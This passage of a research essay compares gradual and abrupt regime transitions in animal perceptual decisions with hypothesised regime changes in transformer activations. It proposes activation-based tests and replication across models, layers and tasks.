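Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, used brain recordings to make a prediction and tested it against behaviour. Rats heard clicks on the left and right and had to turn towards the side with more. From the recordings, the researchers estimated when each decision changed from being driven mainly by the clicks to being driven mainly by the brain's own activity. If the rat had made up its mind at that moment, later clicks shouldn't affect its choice. The behavioural data confirmed this prediction.

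A similar test would suit transformers. Researchers could use activations alone to estimate where a model changes regime, then edit a number in the text just before or just after that point. If the regimes are real, the model should respond differently to the two edits. A clustering method could easily find a boundary where none exists, but that wouldn't make the model respond differently to new text on either side of it.

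### One model, layer or task may not speak for others

The answer may depend on which layer researchers examine. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* compares LIP with the superior colliculus, another region involved in eye movements. Average activity was similar in the two regions, but on single trials it drifted in LIP and came in bursts in the superior colliculus. Transformer layers could differ in the same way, with sharp borders between words in an early layer and the type of problem represented by degrees in a middle one.

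Whether activity jumps or changes gradually can also depend on the task. Shadlen and colleagues point out that LIP activity can jump when a monkey quickly plans an eye movement to a visible target, but changes gradually when evidence arrives as a sequence of shapes. A transformer might switch abruptly between refusing and complying yet move gradually from prose to arithmetic. Architecture can also limit which modes are possible. Gibson and colleagues found all four of their algorithms in almost every variant of the transformer they trained, but a one-layer model never learned the two that rely on pairs of symbols.

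Researchers should therefore repeat the experiment across models, layers and tasks, but choose one main combination in advance to guard against chance findings. Some combinations may show both gradual and abrupt change. In Luo and colleagues' rats, evidence built up gradually before a rapid transition, and the researchers' model reproduced both ramping and stepping neurons. A transformer could likewise gather evidence for an answer gradually, then abruptly change how it handles new information once it has settled on one.
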